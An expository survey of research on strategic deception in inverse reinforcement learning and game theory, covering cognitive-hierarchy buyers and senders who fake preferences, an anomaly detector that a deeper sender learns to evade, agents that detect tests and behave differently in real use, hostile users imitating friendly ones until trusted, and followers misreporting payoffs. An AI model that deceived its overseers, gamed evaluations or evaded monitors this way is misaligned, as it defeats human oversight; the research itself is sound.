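In one example, a game-show player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs the player 100. The player can pay 1 to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the player should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.97 and the value of opening the right-hand door to 6.7.

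With a second player, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one. Two growls are weaker evidence of where the tiger is if the other player opened a door between them, which depends on what that player had heard, wanted and believed. The interactive version of the model therefore includes a model of the other player in the state of the world. Each possible model is either a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, or a set of beliefs and preferences on which the other player acts rationally. To update its beliefs, a player works out what the other player would have done under each model, what the other player would have observed as a result, and how the other player's beliefs would then have changed.

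Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can read or alter another's beliefs directly, so an agent that wants a learner to believe something false has to do something the learner will observe.

The other party's beliefs may include beliefs about the first party's beliefs, and so on without end. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the model stops at a chosen depth. In the numbering that Alon and colleagues use for their coffee-drinkers and house buyers:

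- a level −1 agent acts sincerely;
- a level 0 learner assumes a level −1 agent and runs plain Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL);
- a level 1 agent assumes a level 0 learner and plans around its inference;
- a level 2 learner assumes a level 1 agent and inverts that agent's policy.

With M candidate models at every level, an agent reasoning to depth l has to solve about M^l decision problems. For example, ten models and a depth of three require about a thousand.

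A learner or agent can model only those that reason to a shallower depth than it does. To model a level 1 agent, a level 0 learner would have to model the agent's model of the learner, including the prediction the learner was in the middle of making. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this difficulty to the halting problem, which is unsolvable because no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

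They prefer this approach to equilibrium because a game may have several equilibria and no obvious way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium strategy doesn't specify how to treat an opponent who departs from it. The drawback is that a party's plan is only as good as its model of the opponent.

### A buyer and a seller

Alon and colleagues apply the model to a shop with an apple and an orange at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer is the agent and the seller is the learner. Let r be the buyer's preference for a fruit, d the distance to it and m its price. The two preferences add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Only the buyer knows r, and the seller initially believes every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The buyer and seller meet once, in three stages.

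1. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, which earns r − d. The seller watches.
2. The seller sets the two prices.
3. The buyer buys one fruit, which earns the buyer r − m and the seller m.

A level −1 buyer treats the first and third stages as separate choices and follows the softmax rule. Because each pair of numbers adds up to 10, the apple beats the orange by 2(r − d), where r and d refer to the apple, and the buyer picks it with probability

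P₋₁(apple | r, d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(r − d)))

where β measures how reliably the buyer picks the better option. The level 0 seller applies Bayes' theorem to the fruit it saw the buyer choose, and then sets a price:

p₀(r | choice) ∝ P₋₁(choice | r, d) · p(r)

m₀ = the price m that maximises the average of m · P₋₁(buyer pays m | r, m) under p₀

A level 1 buyer adds the consequences of that price to the value of its first choice:

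Q₁(choice) = r − d + the expected value of r − m₀ in the third stage

where the last term refers to whichever fruit the buyer will buy. The level 2 seller uses the level 0 seller's first formula with P₁, the level 1 buyer's policy, in place of P₋₁. Nothing in the buyer's reward mentions deception, unlike the weighted scores that route planners use. Any deception comes from the buyer's wish to pay less.

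The effects are easiest to follow if buyers never choose at random. A sincere buyer walks to a fruit only if r is greater than d. If the buyer walks seven steps, the seller knows the fruit is worth at least 7 to the buyer and charges 7, which guarantees a sale. If the buyer walks three steps, the seller has learned little and does best to charge 5 for each fruit. The numbers for this simplified shop are new calculations. Alon and colleagues report most of their results as plots.

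Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A sincere buyer walks to the orange and earns 0.5. The seller then charges 9 for oranges, and the buyer earns another 0.5, for a total of 1. A level 1 buyer eats the unwanted apple first, at a loss of 0.5. The seller then charges 5 for each fruit, and the buyer buys the orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 4.

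In the simplified shop, a level 1 buyer always takes the nearer fruit if it is within 1⅔ steps, whatever its preferences. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, this happened up to a distance of about two. At intermediate distances, the buyer fakes only when its preference is fairly weak. If one fruit is seven steps away, a sincere buyer walks to it when it is worth more than 7, and a level 1 buyer when it is worth more than 8. In the simulations, which included some randomness, the level 1 threshold was about 7.5. Randomness also let buyers mislead when both fruits were equally far. A level 1 buyer that valued the apple at 6 took it only about half the time, while a sincere buyer would almost always have taken it.

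When a buyer takes a fruit one step away, the level 2 seller ignores the choice and keeps the prices equal, because every level 1 buyer would have taken that fruit. When a buyer walks seven steps, the seller concludes that the fruit is worth at least 8 and charges 8. The level 2 seller thus gives less weight than the naive seller to the choice of a nearby fruit and more weight to the choice of a distant one. Alon and colleagues found the same in their simulations.

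In the simplified shop, a level 3 buyer walks seven steps only for a fruit worth more than 8.5. As the levels rise, this threshold goes from 7 to 8, 8.5, 8.75 and so on towards 9, with each change half the size of the one before. At 9, neither side would change its behaviour any further. In the simulations, the level 3 buyer behaved much like the level 1 buyer, and Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of extra depth level off in settings like theirs.

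They use mutual information to measure how much the first choice reveals. Mutual information here is the average number of bits that an observer who knows the buyer's policy learns about the buyer's preference from that choice. The values for the simplified shop are as follows.

| Distance to the nearer fruit | Sincere buyer | Level 1 buyer | Level 3 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0 |
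| 3 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simulations show a similar pattern. A sincere buyer's choice reveals most when the fruits are about equally far away. The level 1 buyer's choice reveals much less, especially when one fruit is close, and the level 3 buyer's reveals slightly less than the level 1 buyer's at some distances.

Alon and colleagues also measure how far a choice moves the seller's beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. When a buyer in the simplified shop takes a fruit three steps away, a level 0 seller's beliefs move by 0.51 bits and a level 2 seller's by 0.32. They use the same measure for the seller's error, comparing the buyer's actual policy with the one the seller expects. In the simulations, this error was much larger for a level 0 seller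 facing a level 1 buyer than for a level 2 seller facing a level 3 buyer.

### Posing as a random sender

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, turn the buyer's trick into a general definition. An agent's policy is deceptive if three things hold:

1. by the agent's own reckoning, the policy is worth at least as much as any other;
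2. in some set of rounds, the learner gives a false type at least as much probability as the true one;
3. the learner acts on this belief and does worse as a result.

The first two conditions are V(π†) ≥ V(π) for every policy π, and P(θ* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h) for some false type θ*, where π† is the deceptive policy, θ† is the true type and h is the history so far. Ideally, the third condition would compare the learner's reward with the reward a deeper learner that could detect the deception would have received. A shallow learner cannot calculate that, so the researchers compare the reward it received with the reward it expected.

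The second condition is the test that route planners apply to a deceptive step. The third resembles Abdulhai and colleagues' loss, but its baseline is the learner's expectations instead of its prior. This matters in equilibrium, where a learner's expectations are correct on average, so the average shortfall is zero. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same work, adds a fourth condition, that the agent reasons more deeply than the learner and so escapes notice. The definition therefore covers only deception that a difference in depth makes possible, and the thief and the guard of the equilibrium model cannot deceive each other in this sense.

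The researchers test it in a 12-round repeated ultimatum game. In each round, a sender (the agent) has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver (the learner) a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing.

A level −1 sender is one of three types. The random type makes every offer from 0 to 1 with equal probability and ignores the replies. The other two are threshold types, which try to keep more than 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. They open with an offer near zero, then offer less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. A level 0 receiver tries to infer the sender's type. It rejects a threshold sender's offers until they stop improving, but accepts any offer from a random sender because rejecting would not improve later offers.

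A sender therefore gains by appearing random. A level 1 sender does this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cutting its offers sharply. The receiver believed the sender was random throughout all 12 rounds. On average, senders with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and those with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more.

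The trick works because Bayesian inference compares the types on the receiver's list with one another without testing whether any of them is plausible. Suppose the sender follows its opening offer with eleven offers of 0.1 or less. A truly random sender would do this about seven times in a billion. But a random sender is equally likely to produce any exact sequence of offers, and the receiver's update uses only the probability of the exact sequence under each type.

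The trick also works only if the sender can imitate a type that the receiver treats better than the sender's own. Here that is the random type, and if it were not on the receiver's list, the sender would have to find another.

### Detecting behaviour that fits no model

The receiver cannot model a level 1 sender, but it can detect that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues compare the receiver's situation to that of an ant colony with a parasite that looks like an ant but eats instead of working. Their defence, the ℵ-mechanism (pronounced "aleph"), runs two tests on every type in the receiver's list after each round.

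The first test is whether the behaviour is typical of the type. If the type ignores the history, as the random sender does, the receiver can compare how often each offer has appeared with how often it should have. If the type reacts to the replies, the receiver simulates many sequences of offers, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sequence that repeats offers too often compresses better than the simulated ones.

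The second test compares the receiver's total reward so far with the totals it would expect from that type. A type that fails either test in any round is permanently removed from the list.

Once the list is empty, the receiver stops trying to infer the sender's type and switches to a punishing policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, so both sides get nothing. A level 1 sender can simulate the receiver and foresee this punishment, so the threat changes the sender's behaviour before the receiver has to carry it out.

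With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The senders still posed as random agents, but had to vary their offers and make some generous ones. The researchers describe the result as fairer but potentially less lucrative.

Their second test uses the game described above in which the agent should reveal part of what it knows. The agent picks top or bottom, the learner picks left, middle or right, and the game lasts 12 rounds. A sincere agent reveals the state, and a level 0 learner then picks the column where it loses nothing. A level 1 agent opens with a misleading move, the learner picks the wrong column, and the agent's reward is on average 7 points higher than the learner's. A level 2 learner expects the misleading move, picks the right-hand column and wins 2 points a round.

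Here the agent reasons less deeply than the learner, so the researchers give the agent the detector. The level 1 agent notices that no level 0 learner would keep choosing the right-hand column, and switches to the action with the best worst-case outcome, which happens to be the sincere one. The level 2 learner responds with the harmless column, and both sides earn 0.

That is better for the agent than losing 2 a round, but the partly revealing strategy described earlier would do better still, earning the agent at least 1 a round on average without any estimate of how deeply the opponent reasons. The detector, however, also works in games such as the ultimatum game, where the players' interests overlap and there may be no single equilibrium value to rely on.

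#### A sender that knows the detector

A deeper agent can simulate the detector as easily as it simulates the rest of the learner. Alon, Barnby and colleagues give the sender full knowledge of the tests, and the sender with the 0.1 threshold learns to stay just inside them. It poses as random until it can no longer profit within the limits, then makes an offer that sets off the alarm. It never reveals its true type, and it has learned a new way to hide it. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control.

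The detector still limits how much the sender can take, because a sender posing as random must now make offers that a random sender would plausibly make. It resembles the guard's accounts in the thief game in this way, but it doesn't guarantee a cap on what the sender takes. Its usefulness also depends on two settings that the receiver must choose before knowing whom it will meet.

No combination of settings was best against every sender. Against the 0.1 sender, some combinations left the receiver's reward about the same as without a defence, and others cut it by more than half. The 0.5 sender played only when the tests were loose, because stricter tests forced it into offers not worth making. Strict tests also made the receiver reject money from senders that really were random.

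The false alarms are unsurprising if we take the printed rule literally. With the reward setting at 0.3, the receiver accepts a type only if its total lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the totals the receiver simulated. A random sender's first offer alone would fall outside that range about half the time.

### Misplaced suspicion

A suspicious learner can lose money to an agent that is hiding nothing. In the simplified shop, put the fruits three and seven steps away and let the buyer's preference take any value from 0 to 10. The seller's average revenue is then:

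| | Sincere buyer | Level 1 buyer | Level 3 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 seller | 5.60 | 5.40 | 5.30 |
| Level 2 seller | 5.30 | 5.60 | 5.45 |

When a sincere buyer walks seven steps, the level 2 seller charges 8 and loses the buyers who value the fruit at between 7 and 8, because they buy the other fruit for 2 instead. If every buyer is either sincere or level 1, the seller should be suspicious only when more than 60 per cent of them are level 1.

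*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem in the 12-round ultimatum game, pairing a level 2 receiver with senders that reason to different depths. The receiver benefits from its extra depth against a level 1 sender. It recognises the sender's pretence and rejects low offers to seem more demanding than it is, so the sender raises its offers.

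The level 2 receiver takes five rounds on average to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for a level 0 receiver. The level 2 receiver is slower because it has to rule out a level 1 sender acting randomly on purpose.

The level 2 receiver loses more against a simple threshold sender, which raises its offers only after a rejection. The receiver expects any strategic sender to open with a fairly high offer in order to look random. Since the threshold sender opens with almost nothing, the receiver rules out a strategic sender, concludes that the sender is random, and accepts nearly everything. Because the receiver never rejects, the offers stay low and the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. A level 0 receiver would have pushed the same sender's offers up to its limit.

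The researchers also made the senders' choices much noisier to test whether randomness alone would cause suspicion. The level 2 receiver then mistook a random sender for an erratic strategic one, and did not suspect it of trying to deceive. The researchers conclude that misplaced suspicion requires both ambiguous behaviour and a learner that reads intention into it.

They propose this as a mechanism for paranoia, in which people explain events by the hidden malice of others. The evidence so far is a simulation. They also describe a human experiment to test the idea, in which they expect people with high paranoia to treat simple computer opponents as deeper reasoners than they are. The mechanism also matches paranoia only partly. In the most harmful case, the over-thinking receiver becomes passive and accepts bad offers, whereas suspicion of malice would more naturally lead to rejecting them.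 A detector that is set too strictly does lead the receiver to reject offers, but without any deep reasoning.

In an interview with AIhub, Nitay Alon presents these results as an answer to why people reason about one another only to a limited depth. Reasoning that is deep enough to help in a hostile setting is harmful in a friendly one.

Much of the harm comes from the model's rule that a level k party assumes its opponent is at exactly level k − 1. Alon, Schulz and colleagues suggest that the party instead assign probabilities to all the lower levels, which takes more computation. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a model that does this. Each party keeps a probability for every level its opponent might have, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and responds to the average prediction across levels. One parameter sets how quickly the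 party revises them. A level 2 seller of this kind would start to trust its customers after meeting enough sincere ones.

A learner gains nothing by revising its estimate of an opponent that reasons more deeply than any level the learner can represent. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of about 1.6 levels, and language models can go further in at least some games. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) measures depth with games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different action. Beyond depth 4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played one level short of the target, while Google's Gemma 4 tended to fail only at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet miscounted the steps of reasoning the game required, but it still chose the best response to the opponent it assumed.

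Being able to reason about another agent to a given depth when asked is different from using that reasoning to deceive. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models played poker against one another with and without a memory of earlier hands. Models without memory bluffed by raising on weak cards regardless of the opponent. Only models with memory bluffed because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

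## How much of a strategic agent's goal can be recovered

If a seller's customers all choose the same fruit whatever they prefer, the seller can't learn what each of them wants, even with more data or deeper reasoning. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if no two of its possible values would produce the same observations. An agent's reward function usually isn't identifiable even when the agent is sincere, and a strategic agent adds more ambiguity.

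### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does adding a bonus that a later penalty cancels. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 5 for leaving the café exactly cancels a bonus of 4.5 for arriving one step earlier. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies every change to a reward function that preserves a task's optimal policies. The data can narrow the candidates only to a set of reward functions that differ by such changes.

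A constant reward is a bigger problem, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does is indifferent, and all behaviour is optimal for it. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can exclude this explanation, even if repeated, because an indifferent agent may happen to act just like an agent with real preferences. They therefore guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward only when the true reward is not constant. The softmax likelihood removes the problem by assuming that an indifferent agent chooses at random.

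Observing a sincere, optimal agent in enough different environments resolves most of the remaining uncertainty about its goal, but only if the observer knows how the agent turns that goal into behaviour.

### The goal and the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the agent's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

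They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. A colleague who walks to the café may therefore

- want good coffee and plan well;
- want nothing at all and walk to the café regardless;
- hate good coffee and always choose what serves that wish worst.

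All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the colleague elsewhere cannot separate them.

Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Reversing both the goal and the planning adds almost nothing to the program, so a colleague who hates coffee and plans in reverse is about as simple an explanation as one who loves coffee and plans well. A colleague who wants nothing is simpler still, because that explanation contains little beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which every explanation must contain. An explanation that people would find reasonable must also record which choices were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this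 last claim but do not prove it, and their results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.

If the learner knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The softmax rule with a positive α is such an assumption. Without it, the learner could not distinguish a coffee lover with α = 1 from a coffee hater with α = −1, because both walk to the café with probability 0.73.

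Armstrong and Mindermann have human error in mind, but a planner can also include a plan to mislead. In the earlier example, one in five of the defender's users is hostile. If hostile users now act friendly every time until the defender trusts them, their concealed hostile goal produces the same data as a sincere friendly goal, so the probability that a user is hostile is still 0.20 after a thousand friendly actions.

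Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two candidate agents agree on everything a tester can observe, no test based on those observations can tell them apart. In one example, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, a second follows the guardrails and fails without them, and a third wants the shortest route and uses the guardrails to judge when a shortcut through the lava is unwise. All three pass every test, and more layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them. The theorem is almost true by definition, so it matters only if such agents exist, which is plausible whenever an agent can detect a test and adjust its behaviour.

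### What can break the tie

The defender can separate the types if acting friendly costs a hostile user more than a friendly one. Suppose a hostile user loses 1 in every round of friendly behaviour, because it must do useful work and leave the valuable files alone. Once the defender grants full access, the user can betray it for a single gain of 20. The discount factor is 0.9, and a user who never bothers to imitate gets 0. If the defender grants access after n friendly rounds, imitation is worth

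20 × 0.9ⁿ − (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 30 × 0.9ⁿ − 10

Imitation has a positive payoff as long as 0.9ⁿ is above 1/3. After 10 rounds, 0.9ⁿ is 0.349 and imitation earns 0.46. After 11 rounds, 0.9ⁿ is 0.314 and imitation loses 0.59, so a defender that waits 11 rounds screens out the hostile users.

If an agent loses c in each round of imitation and receives a prize B after n rounds, imitation is profitable as long as γⁿ > c / (c + (1 − γ)B), where γ is the agent's discount factor. The wait needed to make imitation unprofitable therefore depends on c, B and γ.

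| Cost per round | Prize | Discount factor | Longest wait for which imitation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.9 | 10 rounds |
| 1 | 20 | 0.99 | 18 rounds |
| 1 | 200 | 0.9 | 28 rounds |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.9 | 28 rounds |
| 0 | 20 | 0.9 | no limit |

Making the prize ten times as large less than triples the wait needed, because the hostile user heavily discounts a distant prize. But if the hostile user loses nothing by behaving in a friendly way, no wait is long enough.

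Screening also hurts friendly users. A friendly user with the same discount factor values access after 11 rounds at only 31 per cent of the value of immediate access. The defender also has to commit to the rule. If hostile users expect an 11-round wait, they give up at once, so anyone who acts friendly in the first round must be friendly. The defender then has no reason to make that user wait ten more rounds, but if it grants access early, hostile users can gain from imitating friendly ones again and will return.

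The rule also assumes that hostile users weigh costs and prizes as the formula does. The defender needs a lower limit on the cost and upper limits on the prize and on the users' patience. A hostile user whose prize exceeds the assumed limit will pass the screen, and the defender will then be wrongly certain that it is friendly.

Another way to break the tie is to make it hard for the agent to know when betrayal is safe. Santos-Grueiro shows that if tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any set of actions can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the information (in natural-logarithm units) that the agent's observations carry about which one it is in. If a cue lets the agent guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points. An agent that relies on this cue and betrays in 55 per cent of real cases will therefore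 also betray in at least 45 per cent of tests. If the cue is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit is above 100 percentage points and doesn't constrain the agent's behaviour.

### Payoffs behind observed play

In inverse game theory, the learner watches several players and looks for payoffs that would make their behaviour an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that a constant reward is again a solution, because any play is an equilibrium of a game in which every outcome has a payoff of zero. They avoid this problem by searching only among payoff functions of a given form with unknown parameters. On Spanish electricity-market data, their method predicted prices better than a standard statistical forecasting method.

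With several players, a learner may be unable to tell even what kind of game they are playing. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If a learner sees both hunting the stag, it can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. That fits a game in which hunting the stag is best whatever the other hunter does, but it also fits one with a second equilibrium, in which one hunter chases the stag and the other the hare. A learner that chose the wrong game would predict badly as soon as one hunter changed strategy. Freihaut and Ramponi address this by assuming that the players choose with some randomness, as in the softmax rule, so that each game has only one equilibrium.

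Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study how many observations a learner needs to estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with the players' behavior. For exact equilibria, no number is enough in general. For example, if a player always takes the second of two actions, the consistent payoffs are those in which the second action is at least as good as the first. If the player instead takes the first action one time in a million, the two actions must have exactly the same payoff, because players in an exact equilibrium mix only between actions that are equally good for them. The two sets are very different, but a learner could watch for a long time without seeing any difference in play.

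The problem becomes manageable if players use each of their actions with at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 5 per cent, the learner needs about 59 observations to be 95 per cent sure of seeing a particular action. It then needs a number of observations proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions, ε the permitted error in the set and δ the permitted probability of failure. Halving the error takes four times as much data. If the players are only near equilibrium, so that either could gain up to τ by deviating, the minimum probability is unnecessary but the requirement is divided by τ. The closer the players are to a perfect equilibrium, the more data the learner needs. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for small errors, no method can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

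In all three studies the players respond to one another and ignore the learner. Barbara and colleagues also hold the players' strategies fixed while the learner watches. If bidders instead know that an auction house will use their bids to set future minimum prices, their bidding is an equilibrium of a larger game that includes the auction house, and their true payoffs may lie outside the set that the learner computes. The estimate still converges at the stated rate, because that rate describes how fast the learner measures behaviour, so more data would only make the learner more certain of the wrong set.

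### Learning a follower's payoffs by probing

A learner that is also a player can vary its own strategy and observe how the agent responds. Most work on this uses a Stackelberg game in which the learner leads and the agent follows.

A follower's goal is easier to recover if the follower sometimes makes mistakes. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the follower has two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 0.9 whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower always takes the first, so the leader never learns whether the second is slightly worse or much worse. A follower that obeys the softmax rule sometimes takes the worse action, at a rate that reveals the gap. With α = 7.6, a value that earlier studies estimated from human behaviour, it does so about 32 per cent of the time.

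The information matters because the follower's rare action gives the leader 100 if the leader plays its first action and −99 if it plays its second. Against a perfect follower, the second action is slightly better for the leader, giving 1.1 instead of 0.9. Against the softmax follower, the first action gives about 32 on average and the second about −31.

Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions who can see the follower's exact probabilities needs only m different strategies to recover the follower's payoffs, however many actions the follower has. The leader recovers the differences in payoff between the follower's actions, which are all that affect the follower's choices. If the leader sees only one action at a time, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to m and in inverse proportion to the probability of the follower's rarest response. Against perfectly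 rational followers, earlier methods could need exponentially many observations in the worst case. Noise in the follower's choices helps only up to a point, since learning was also slower in Wu and colleagues' simulations when the follower was very erratic.

These results require the leader to know α. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies zero-sum games where α is unknown, and finds that a careful player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic player with a lot at stake. For example, a reward gap of 0.1 with α = 7.6 produces the same choices as a gap of 0.76 with α = 1. The paper separates the two cases by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If the learner fixes the wrong size, it still recovers the relative importance of each part of the reward.

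Followers in Wu and colleagues' model see the leader's strategy, so they may well know that they are being studied. The model assumes that they don't act on this knowledge and respond to every strategy according to their true payoffs. A follower that wanted to hide a preference could take both actions equally often. The leader would then infer equal payoffs, which would fit the follower's behavior but not its true preference. The players that Virk and colleagues study are also naturally erratic rather than deliberately so. If a player deliberately chose more erratically, a learner that assumed a fixed α would infer that the player had less at stake, while one that assumed a fixed reward size would infer that the player reasoned less well.

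#### Recovering only what matters

A leader needs to know the follower's reward function only well enough to choose a good strategy. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* calls a reward strategically identifiable if the leader can learn that much about it, and examines when observation is enough for this.

Watching how an agent responds to a single strategy may not be enough to recover its goal. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a reserve half the time and the south the other half. Poachers get 0 from hunting in the south. One poacher gets 4 from hunting in the north when the rangers are away and −2 when they are there, an average of 1. Another gets 1 in the north either way. Both respond identically to this patrol, but if the rangers move north permanently, the first poacher mostly leaves and the second carries on. Rangers who mistook the first for the second would think patrols were useless.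 The paper proves that in some games the same problem arises for every fixed strategy the leader (here, the rangers) could choose. In those games, even with unlimited data, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a certain level.

The leader can solve this by deliberately varying its strategy. After a warm-up phase, the paper's algorithm chooses in each round the patrol whose response should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The leader's shortfall, compared with what it could earn if it knew the true reward, then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it. The paper proves that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with how sharply the follower distinguishes good actions from bad. In a simulated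 anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that could observe a precomputed equilibrium.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) use the same principle in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* and prove that the leader's estimate converges to the true value as the number of rounds grows. They also allow for a leader that must balance learning against its own costs.

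Both papers assume that the follower responds to each strategy by the softmax rule on its true reward, ignoring any effect on later rounds. Active probing gives a follower that does look ahead more opportunities to mislead, because the leader repeatedly tests it and acts on its responses. For example, a poacher who expects this season's responses to determine next season's patrols has a reason to hunt now in places they don't care about.

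## Misreporting payoffs to a learner that commits to a strategy

A poacher who hunts in places they don't care about to shift next season's patrols can extend this deception. The simplest way is to imitate a poacher with different payoffs, responding to every patrol exactly as that poacher would. The rangers then accurately learn the imitated poacher's payoffs instead of the real ones, and commit to the patrol that would be best against that poacher.

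As before, the learner leads in a Stackelberg game and probes the agent until it can work out its best commitment. Researchers usually compress the probing into one step, in which the agent reports a set of payoffs, true or false. They ignore both sides' gains and losses during learning, assuming that this phase is short compared with the time the learner spends playing what it has learned. After the learner commits, the agent must keep responding according to the payoffs it reported. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the term imitative deception for consistently acting on false payoffs, and expect it to be the most common kind of deception because it is the simplest.

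### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender (the learner) has one guard and two targets. An attacker (the agent) values target A at 2 and target B at 1, and gets nothing from striking a covered target. The defender loses 1 if the attacker strikes an uncovered target. The defender commits to covering A with probability c and B with probability 1 − c. The attacker knows c but not which target the guard will cover.

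Attacking A is worth 2(1 − c) to the attacker and attacking B is worth c, so the attacker is indifferent when c = 2/3. If the defender covers A less than that, the attacker attacks A and succeeds more often. If the defender covers A more, the attacker switches to B, which is uncovered more than two-thirds of the time. The defender therefore does best at c = 2/3, under the usual convention that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which here means attacking A. (The defender can bring this about by covering A very slightly less.) The attacker gets 2/3 and the defender gets −1/3.

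Now suppose the attacker responds to every trial patrol as though both targets were worth 1, always choosing the one with less cover. The defender concludes that this attacker has no favourite and splits the guard's time evenly. The attacker strikes A and gets 2 × 1/2 = 1, while the defender's payoff falls to −1/2. This is the defender's maximin value, the most it can guarantee against any attacker, because however it splits the guard's time, one of the targets is uncovered at least half the time.

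| Values the attacker acts on | Coverage of A | Target attacked | Attacker's true payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 1 (honest) | 0.667 | A | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| A = 1.02, B = 1 | 0.505 | A | 0.990 | −0.495 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.500 | A or B | 1 or 0.500 | −0.500 |
| A = 1, B = 2 | 0.333 | B | 0.333 | −0.333 |

The last row shows that an attacker can misreport its payoffs too much. Pretending to prefer B draws the guard away from A, but the attacker then has to attack B to stay consistent with its reported payoffs.

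The attacker gains more from lying when its true preference for one target is stronger. If A is worth v and B is worth 1, an honest attacker earns v/(v + 1), which is always less than 1, while one that claims equal values earns v/2. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, use v = 3, where the lie doubles the attacker's payoff from 3/4 to 3/2. They point out that the defender cannot tell this attacker from one that really does value the targets equally, since the two respond identically to every patrol.

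### Which outcomes an agent can induce

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out exactly what an agent can achieve by reporting false payoffs. Call an outcome (x, j) if the learner commits to strategy x and the agent responds with action j. The agent can induce this outcome if and only if

u(x, j) ≥ M

where u is the learner's payoff and M is its maximin value.

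The agent cannot induce an outcome that gives the learner less than M, because the learner can always secure M by committing to its maximin strategy. The agent can induce any outcome (x, j) that gives the learner at least M by acting as if it would answer x with j and every other strategy with the response that gives the learner the lowest payoff. No other strategy then gives the learner more than M, so the learner chooses x.

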